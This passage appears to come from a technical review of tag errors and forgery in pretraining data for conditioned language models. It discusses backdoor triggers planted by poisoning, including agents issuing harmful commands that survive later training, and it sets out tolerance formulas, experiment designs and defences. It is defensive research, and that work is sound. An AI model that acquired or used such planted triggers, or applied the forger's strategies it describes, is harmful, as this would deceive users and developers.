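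Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, turned them into agents that write computer commands, and checked whether a trigger still made them issue a harmful command. With 250 poisoned documents, the rate was 0% in all five settings tested. Larger numbers of poisoned documents gave uneven results. With 50,000 documents and a rare phrase as the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.8% of prompts. The 4-billion-parameter model, which had more clean data, did so on only 0.8%, compared with 1.4% when it had 2,500 poisoned documents. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be due to chance, but the number of poisoned documents alone does not predict these results.

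The outcome also varies with the behaviour and the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that planted misclassification had a success rate at or near 100% in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2–15% in Llama-3.1-8B. That same model was among the easiest to train to stop refusing harmful requests. An attempt to steer the sentiment of the output worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. A developer therefore cannot take a safe number of wrong documents from a published experiment on a different behaviour.

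The strongest evidence that dilution works comes from research on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. They put the same insertions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on each. For a given number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised nearly every type of text less well. This comparison, with more data but the same model size, is largely missing from the work of Souly and colleagues.

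The two results may be compatible. A biography resembles many other texts in the corpus, so clean documents also influence how the model continues it, and adding more of them strengthens that influence. They have no such influence on a trigger phrase that appears in none of them. If this explanation is right, larger corpora should protect rare prompts better than they protect against triggers. Alternatively, any rare association may weaken when more training separates its appearances. The count would then have to rise with the data for triggers too. The difference matters because current models train on far more tokens than these experiments used (Wei and colleagues cite 15 trillion for Llama 3).

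### Can later training remove the behaviour?

Developers train a pretrained model further before releasing it, and this could erase what a few wrong documents taught it. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. After at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 switched less than 30% of the time, and similar training brought Pythia's rate close to zero. However, a developer who doesn't know what someone has planted may have no such examples.

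Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that ordinary instruction training removed much of a preference for one company over another, planted without a trigger. The results suggest that larger models recover better, since the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

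For triggers, Hu and colleagues found the opposite. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put their models through three stages of clean training: imitation of good answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. After all three stages, the more effective of their two triggers had a success rate over 32 attempts of 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. In the largest model, the rate had hardly changed since the first stage, when it was 92.0%. The rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. Without the trigger, the models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples.

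One explanation for the difference is that later training corrects only the behaviour that its examples bring out. Ordinary conversations include many comparisons of companies and products, but almost none contain a trigger chosen by a stranger. But the evidence on triggers is mixed. Souly and colleagues note that Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a trigger that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, while one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

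If a developer uses tags only in pretraining, no later training example shows the model how to respond when the tag and the trigger appear together. For superhuman requests, a developer could not write corrective examples even in principle, because they would have to be human-written documents of superhuman quality. Later training can instead teach the model to refuse such requests or answer them at a human level.

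Developers may be able to limit the effect of wrong tags by placing doubtful documents early in training, if they can at least partly predict which tags are wrong, for example because the errors come from a known period. Wei and colleagues found that models did not retain inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorised those from the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. It is uncertain whether triggers fade in the same way.

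### Drift, triggers and rare prompts compared

The bound on average drift and the 99% in the trigger example describe the same learner with different prompts. Sort all prompts into kinds z that do not overlap. Let u(z) be the share of users' prompts of each kind and s(z) the contamination given that kind. The share of outputs that follow the wrongly tagged documents is then

Σ u(z) · s(z)

If users' prompts are distributed like the tagged training documents, u(z) equals ηf₁(z) + (1 − η)f₀(z). This cancels the denominator of s(z), so the sum becomes Σ ηf₁(z) = η. Low contamination for some prompts exactly offsets high contamination for others, so the total effect stays within the contamination share. If the prompts are distributed differently, the total effect may exceed that share.

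An attacker who can write the prompts will put the trigger in every one, so in the earlier example 99% of the outputs would follow the forged documents. Users with demanding work also change the mix of prompts, though unintentionally. If 5% of a laboratory's requests ask for exceptional quality, as in the second example, about 4.5% of all its outputs will resemble the AI-written documents, which is 45 times the contamination share. Among people who use the same model for letters and summaries, the rate could be below 0.1%.

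Cleaning up the tags also affects average damage and triggers differently. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measure average damage as the rise in perplexity on clean text. They prove that in a smooth model it rises with the square of the poisoned share, so cutting the share tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. In their pretraining runs, the damage followed a power law whose exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. With any positive exponent, average damage fades as the share falls. Contamination given the trigger falls much more slowly. In the example, removing nine-tenths of the forged documents lowers it only from 99% to 91%. The remaining 100 documents might be too few for a network to learn from, but the protection would then come from their small number rather than from the lower contamination.

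So a small rate of forgery does most of its harm on particular prompts, if the forger's documents share a feature that genuine ones lack. Scattered errors share no such feature, and at these rates they mainly cause slight drift. False claims planted without a trigger fall between these two cases. Accidental errors can still dominate the model's response to a rare prompt when the wrongly tagged documents are concentrated under that prompt's tag, as with prompts for Danish text or for the highest quality rating.

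Some triggers work without an attacker in the conversation. The more effective trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. It worked about as well on examples absent from the training data (92.0%) as on those present in it (92.2%), so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a fixed phrase. A forger who chooses a common enough pattern can rely on users to supply the trigger, but each genuine document containing that pattern adds to n₀ and weakens the effect.

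## Measuring tolerance and raising it

Tolerance is the largest contamination share at which a stated behaviour under a tag stays within a stated margin. A tag has no single tolerance, because the figure depends on the behaviour, the margin and the prompts. For an ideal learner, it follows from the earlier formulas. Take a behaviour that occurs at a rate h₀ in documents that deserve the tag and h₁ in documents that carry it wrongly. For ordinary prompts,

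tolerance = margin / (h₁ − h₀)

If 2% of correctly tagged documents and 50% of wrongly tagged ones contain an insult, a developer who accepts a rise of 0.1 percentage points in insults can tolerate a contamination share of 0.2%.

For prompts with a particular feature, let f₁ and f₀ be its frequency among wrongly and rightly tagged documents, and let s be the largest acceptable share of outputs that follow the wrong documents. Then

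tolerance = s·f₀ / [s·f₀ + (1 − s)·f₁]

Suppose a user requests a level of quality that one in 100 AI documents reaches, but only one in a million human documents. If the user accepts AI-like text 5% of the time, the tolerance is about one wrong tag in 190,000, which is about 400 times stricter than for insults. This calculation assumes an ideal learner, and real models differ from one, so a developer also has to measure the tolerance.

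### Scoring outputs with the tagging classifier

The easiest way to measure tolerance is to score the model's outputs with the same classifier that made the tags, as Korbak and colleagues did with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. But this hides the classifier's errors. If Detoxify misses a certain kind of insult, the model learns to write it under the "good" token, and Detoxify misses it again in the test.

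Suppose 5% of training sentences are toxic and the classifier used to tag them misses a fifth of those, with no false alarms. About 1% of the sentences tagged "good" are then toxic, and an ideal learner given the "good" token writes toxic sentences at that rate. Scoring its output with the same classifier gives a rate of zero, because the learner writes only the kinds of sentences the classifier passed. The measured rate would still be zero if the classifier missed three-fifths of the toxic sentences, although the true rate would then be 3.1%.

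The thirteenfold drop in toxicity that Korbak and colleagues measured is good evidence that the model follows the token, but little evidence about the effect of wrong tags. They also used the same scores to choose training settings, which could favour models that exploit the classifier's mistakes. The test may still catch some of those mistakes, because they scored single sentences in training and whole samples in the test.

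The problem nearly disappears when the tool defines the property. In another of their tasks, a style checker for Python code both tagged the training lines and scored the outputs, and a breach of the style guide is more or less whatever such a checker flags. No tool defines toxicity or authorship, so a developer needs human judges or a classifier with different weaknesses. In the example with 1% toxic sentences, a second classifier that catches 80% of them and makes errors unrelated to the first one's would flag about 0.8% of sentences.

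### An experiment on wrong tags

To measure the effect of wrong tags in pretraining, researchers would need documents of known origin, such as human text archived before 2022 and AI text that they generated themselves on the same subjects. Every run would use the same documents and change only the tags, so any difference between the resulting models would come from the tags. In the clean runs, all the AI documents would be tagged "AI", while in the others some would be tagged "human" instead.

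| What varies | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Contamination share of the "human" tag | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% |
| Kind of error | AI documents chosen at random; AI documents in one language; AI documents with a planted phrase and behaviour |
| Documents that carry the "human" tag | 1 million or 10 million |
| Model size | 150 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters |

Varying the number of tagged documents can show whether tolerance depends on the share of wrongly tagged documents or on their count. For example, 1,000 wrongly tagged documents are 0.1% of a million and 0.01% of ten million. If the remaining human documents are tagged "unknown" so that the whole corpus stays the same size, training takes equally long in both cases. This would avoid a weakness in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, which increased model size and dataset size together. The smallest number of wrongly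 tagged documents in this design is 100, below the 250 that were enough in their experiment.

These values give 24 combinations for each model size, plus two clean runs. Running each three times takes 78 runs, so a laboratory might do the full set only with the smallest model and check selected combinations with the larger ones.

Each model should face three kinds of prompt:

- Ordinary prompts consist of the tag alone or the tag with a short, neutral opening. They measure average drift.
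- Conflicting prompts put the "human" tag before 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 tokens of AI text. They show how much contrary text outweighs the tag. An ideal learner needs the same number of extra tokens for each tenfold cut in the flip rate, so the results would also test that prediction.
- Rare prompts use the affected language, the planted phrase or an opening of exceptional quality. The researchers can count the matching documents in advance and compare the model's output with the contamination given the prompt.

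Judging whether each output resembles AI text is the hardest part. One solution is to put a harmless marker, such as an unusual date format, in all the AI documents, so that a program can count exactly how many outputs contain it. The marker must not appear in the human documents or the prompts.

### How many samples and runs

If a model fails at rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so if a test of n samples finds no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

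| Samples without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A few failures raise the limit quickly. Three failures in 3,000 samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.26%. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model, which could at best have shown a failure rate below 0.07%.

Comparing two models takes more samples when the behaviour also occurs in the clean one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates r₁ and r₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

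n = 7.8 · [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

samples. Distinguishing 2% from 2.5% takes nearly 14,000 from each.

These formulas assume independent samples from the prompts of interest. Three thousand answers to one prompt can show that the failure rate is low for that prompt, but not for others. The sampling settings also matter. Korbak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which can hide a minority of bad documents. A developer should test at temperature 1 as well as with the settings that users will have.

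More samples from one model can't replace more training runs. Jia and Wu separate sampling error from variation between runs. In their three runs on school science questions with a perfectly reliable cue, the share of answers that followed a misplaced cue had a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs. With 500 test questions per run, sampling error alone would give about 1 point. Training may also produce a trigger in some runs and not in others. If a third of runs produced it, there would be a 30% chance that none of three runs did.

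### Swapping the tag on the same prompt

Testing a model without tags can miss its reliance on them. Jia and Wu therefore report three figures for the same questions: accuracy without the cue, accuracy with a misleading cue, and how often the model follows the cue.

For document tags, the researcher would run each prompt with the "human" tag, with the "AI" tag and with none. To avoid sampling noise, they can also fix two continuations of the prompt x in advance, one typical of human text (h) and one typical of AI text (m), and read off their probabilities:

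shift = ln[p(h | human, x) / p(m | human, x)] − ln[p(h | AI, x) / p(m | AI, x)]

The shift measures how strongly the tag changes the model's preference between the two continuations. If each continuation could come only from its own class, an ideal learner's shift would be twice the weight of the tag, or 9.2 nats at a flip rate of 1% in both classes. Continuations that could come from either class make the ideal shift smaller. A shift well above 9.2 nats would therefore show that the model relies on the tag more than the tag's accuracy justifies.

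Jia and Wu's results suggest two precautions. The test should use the exact wording of the training tag. A Qwen3 model trained with "Reward" followed a misplaced cue on 97.0% of questions when the test also used "Reward", 54.7% when it used "Temperature" and 23.3% when it used "Cost". The researcher should also check that the measured answer can change. In one experiment, a model gave option A the highest score on every question, wherever the cue was. It appeared to follow the misplaced cue 17.3% of the time only because the cue marked option A on that share of questions.

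### Finding wrong tags

If the tolerance is too low for the available tags, a developer can improve the tags, change the training or change how the model generates text. Tag dropout, noise-corrected training and guidance help against scattered errors at most. Finding wrong tags, withholding doubtful ones and using a warning tag can also limit some forgery.

Confident learning looks for label errors by training several classifiers, each on part of the data. Each classifier then predicts labels for the part it was not trained on, which it cannot have memorised. The method marks an example as suspect when the prediction contradicts its label with high confidence.

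In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a gradient method as an alternative to confident learning that needs only the trained model. They compared the two methods on 11 sets of image labels using the AUC, the chance that a wrong label looks more suspicious than a right one. Confident learning scored 0.969 and the gradient method 0.958, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the labels the gradient method flagged, 94% were wrong, compared with 85% for confident learning. The gradient method checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds, while the extra training for confident learning took about 23 minutes. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised average accuracy from 77.3% to about 90% with either method.

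The share of examples that a method flags is not itself the error rate:

flagged share = true error rate × recall / precision

Recall is the share of wrong labels that a method finds, and precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. If a method finds half the wrong labels with 95% precision, the share of labels it flags is only 53% of the true error rate.

Wrong labels are harder to detect in text. Across nine tests with language models trained as text classifiers, the gradient method's average AUC was only 0.723, where 0.5 is chance. In most of these tests, about 40% of the labels were wrong. For those tests, the method flagged 40–47% of the examples after one pass through the data, but mostly 1–12% after the models had memorised the labels. A developer should therefore audit an early checkpoint if possible.

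Rare errors are even harder to find. In the image set with the fewest wrong labels (5.2%), the gradient method found 24% of them. When all the labels in that set were right, it flagged 0.2% of them. At those rates, a search through 100,000 documents with 100 wrong tags would flag 24 wrong tags and about 200 right ones. People could check the roughly 224 flagged documents in a few days, but 76 wrong tags would remain.

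Removing suspect examples does not always help. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) ran three error detectors on 870,514 apps. They wanted to predict whether an app had broken the store's rules, but the label recorded only whether it had disappeared from the store. Some developers withdraw harmless apps, and some spam apps stay up for a long time, so the chance of a wrong label depends on the app. Dropping the flagged apps from the training data never improved the model, and dropping more of them made it worse.

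The detectors had apparently found real label errors, because a model trained only on apps that all three had flagged made predictions that ran opposite to the labels of other apps. But the accuracy test used the same kind of label as the training data, so it may have given a model a lower score for no longer reproducing the errors. Testing a tag with its own classifier has a similar problem. Anyone who cleans document tags needs a small test set with labels from another source.

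Error detection can catch a forged tag only if the text or some other evidence contradicts it. A fake "human" article that reads like human writing raises no suspicion on its own, but an odd phrase shared by a thousand of them might. In the trigger example, only about ten of ten million genuine documents contained the phrase, so anyone who compares phrase counts between sources or dates should notice 1,000 more.

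### Withholding doubtful tags

A developer who cannot tell whether a tag fits a document can mark it "unknown" or, for finer distinctions, give it a confidence grade from a classifier. If the grades are accurate, the tag is wrong for 0.1% of the documents graded 99.9%, and a user can request that grade.

Withholding doubtful tags works well when the classifier has low confidence on the documents it gets wrong, but it can backfire when good documents look suspicious. Suppose 100 human documents and ten AI ones match a rare prompt, so contamination is 9%. The classifier flags 90 of the human documents as doubtful because they are unusually polished, but passes all the AI ones because software has rewritten them to evade detection. Withholding the doubtful tags leaves ten of each, so contamination given the prompt rises to 50%.

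A forger can also aim for the highest grade. 100 forged documents make up 0.01% of a tag that covers a million documents, but if they all reach a top grade that covers only 100,000, they make up 0.1% of that grade.

Evidence that a forger cannot change is much more useful. For example, a developer could reserve the "human" tag for pages that an independent archive copied before 2022, when almost no web pages contained AI text, and tag later pages "unknown". If the archive is secure, nobody can add AI text to those copies now. But "human" would then also mean "written before 2022". A user who requests a human-written paper from 2040 would combine a tag and a date that never occurred together in training, and the model might follow either one.

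### Tag dropout

Tag dropout leaves the tag empty on a random share of documents. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues did this for 10% of documents throughout training so that the model could work without tags at any checkpoint. The empty tags also give the model practice at inferring a document's type from the text, which should make it somewhat better at recognising a wrong tag.

Tag dropout leaves the share of wrong tags unchanged. If 1,000 of a million tags are wrong, removing a random 10% leaves 900 wrong tags among 900,000, which is still 0.1%. Any benefit must come from the model relying less on tags, and it may be small, because Higuchi and colleagues' models still failed on very short prompts when half of their documents had no tag. Dropout also offers little protection against forgery, since a document whose tag is missing can still teach the model a trigger.

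### Training with known error rates

If the developer knows how often each tag is wrong, the errors can be subtracted mathematically. Take two classes, A and B, and a tag for each. Let a be the contamination share of tag A and b that of tag B, so these letters no longer mean flip rates. If the wrongly tagged documents are random draws from their true class, the documents under the two tags follow

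p̃_A = (1 − a)·p_A + a·p_B

p̃_B = b·p_A + (1 − b)·p_B

where p_A and p_B are the distributions of the true classes. Multiplying the first equation by 1 − b and the second by a, then subtracting, cancels p_B. The left side becomes (1 − b)·p̃_A − a·p̃_B. On the right, the coefficient of p_A is (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b. Therefore

p_A = [(1 − b)·p̃_A − a·p̃_B] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a is 10% and b is 20%, and insults occur in 6.8% of documents under tag A and 40.4% under tag B. The formula gives an insult rate in class A of (0.8 × 6.8% − 0.1 × 40.4%) / 0.7 = 2%.

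If a + b equals one, both tags have the same mixture of documents, and no calculation can separate the classes. When a + b is close to one, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies every estimation error. Even at low contamination, the formula can fail on individual texts. A typical class B text under tag A has probability almost exactly a·p_B, so the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a slight error in the model can produce a negative probability.

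RCGAN, an image generator by Thekumparampil and colleagues, avoids the subtraction. It corrupts the generated images' labels to match the error rates in the real images' labels, and then the second network compares the two sets. The sets match only if the generated images fit their labels before the corruption.

Thekumparampil and colleagues trained a generator on handwritten digits with half the labels wrong, and 99.4% of the digits it generated belonged to the requested class. They also tried putting the inverse formula into the loss, but this produced garbage images on colour photographs with many wrong labels. They proved that the distance between the true and generated distributions is at most the distance between their corrupted versions multiplied by a factor that grows with the noise. With two classes and equal flip rates ε, the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.02 when ε is 1% and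 5 when ε is 40%.

A second version of RCGAN, which learns the error rates during training, did nearly as well. But on the photographs it at first learned the rates with the classes swapped, because the data alone cannot show which of two groups should be labeled "human". The researchers had to start training from the assumption that most labels were right.

TDSM, the method of Na and colleagues for diffusion models, trains the network to predict separately for each class. It weights these predictions by the probability of each class given the label and the noisy image, then fits the weighted sum to the data. A version for text would use

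p(next token | tag, text) = Σ p(class | tag, text) · p(next token | class, text)

with the sum running over the classes. The network would learn the last factor, and a user's request would select a true class instead of a tag.

With 40% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10, TDSM roughly halved the average FID within each class, to 15.92, still well above the figure for clean labels. It did about as well when it had to estimate the error rates. With the same amount of noise on CIFAR-100, the average was 93.24 with TDSM and 100.04 without it, compared with 66.97 for clean labels, and TDSM made overall image quality worse. On shopping photographs with real labelling errors, TDSM reduced overall FID from 6.67 to 4.94.

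All of these corrections depend on wrong documents being random draws from their class. Suppose the documents that carry tag A wrongly follow another distribution q, while p_B describes the correctly tagged documents in class B. The formula then returns

p_A + [a(1 − b)/(1 − a − b)] · (q − p_B)

The correction subtracts typical class B text that was never under tag A and leaves the wrongly tagged documents in place. If a forger supplies 0.1% of tag A's documents and puts an odd phrase in each of them, the corrected distribution still contains the phrase at a rate of about 0.1%. A detector that misses only Danish AI text causes the same problem, but a developer can estimate separate error rates for Danish. Developers rarely know enough about which documents a forger chose to make a similar estimate.

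### Guidance between tags

Guidance corrects for errors when the model generates text. The earlier form stretches the difference between predictions with a tag and without one. With two tags, the program can contrast them directly, using the model's raw scores for each token:

s = s(A) + κ · [s(A) − s(B)]

If this worked exactly on whole documents, the probability of each would be proportional to p̃_A · (p̃_A/p̃_B)^κ. A setting of zero for κ gives ordinary sampling under tag A. With scattered errors, text from class B is much more common under tag B, so a higher κ suppresses it. Its odds relative to text from class A change by a factor of

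[ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b))]^κ

When both tags have a contamination share of 1% and κ is 0.5, the factor is 1/99, and the share of wrong-class text falls from 1% to about 0.01%.

The calculation assumes that the two classes share no text. But many plain human paragraphs could equally well have been written by an AI, and the same setting makes them about ten times less likely relative to text that only a human would write. The output may therefore become a caricature of human writing. Fan and colleagues note that the adjusted scores no longer form a faithful probability distribution. Their tests measured qualities such as coherence and relevance, not how often the model still produces text from a wrong class.

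Like the earlier form of guidance, a contrast between tags can amplify forged text. In this example, some genuine human text appears under the "AI" tag by mistake, at 1/99 of its frequency under the "human" tag. If that ratio is lower for the forger's text, say 1/1,000, guidance with κ at 0.5 multiplies the forged text's odds relative to genuine human text by about 3. The contrast helps only when the forged text resembles documents that correctly carry the "AI" tag.

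### A warning tag during generation

A model that has learned to predict a tag can also use it as a warning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a warning token inserted into unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of each passage's length. They scored passages with two classifiers and used the higher risk score, so an unsafe passage went unmarked only if both classifiers missed it.

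At each step of generation, the program extends several candidate texts and computes how likely the warning token is to come next. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the token and keeps the most likely of the rest. After further training on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training, an ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Including rewritten web pages, examples of refusals and moral lessons in the pretraining data lowered this to 20.0%, and the full method with the warning token lowered it to about 8%. When the token appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

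In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data, including a warning token, first appeared in pretraining. Filtering by the warning token worked best when the token was present from the start. With ordinary sampling, the base models that first saw the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest.

Neither study varied the share of wrong warnings, but the method should tolerate scattered errors well. If the classifiers miss a share u of some kind of unsafe text, an ideal learner predicts the token in such text with a probability of about 5% × (1 − u). If they miss half, the probability is 2.5%, compared with nearly zero for safe text, so the program still discards the right candidates. The method tolerates wrong labels as a classifier does, because the model outputs the tag here.

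The warning token can also limit forgery if the forged documents contain recognisable harm. When a trigger leads to instructions for a crime, the model should still predict the token because it has seen it with similar text elsewhere, even if every document with the trigger lacked it. Subtly insecure code, or a false claim about two brands of printer, does not resemble anything the classifiers would have marked, so the program would let it through.

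An "AI-written" warning would work the same way for authorship, but it is less reliable for requests for superhuman work. If the model has learned that only AIs write so well, it gives the warning token a high probability after every excellent continuation. Discarding the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities then selects weaker writing. The developer can still use the probability to detect when the "human" tag is no longer controlling the output, because it will be high for every candidate.
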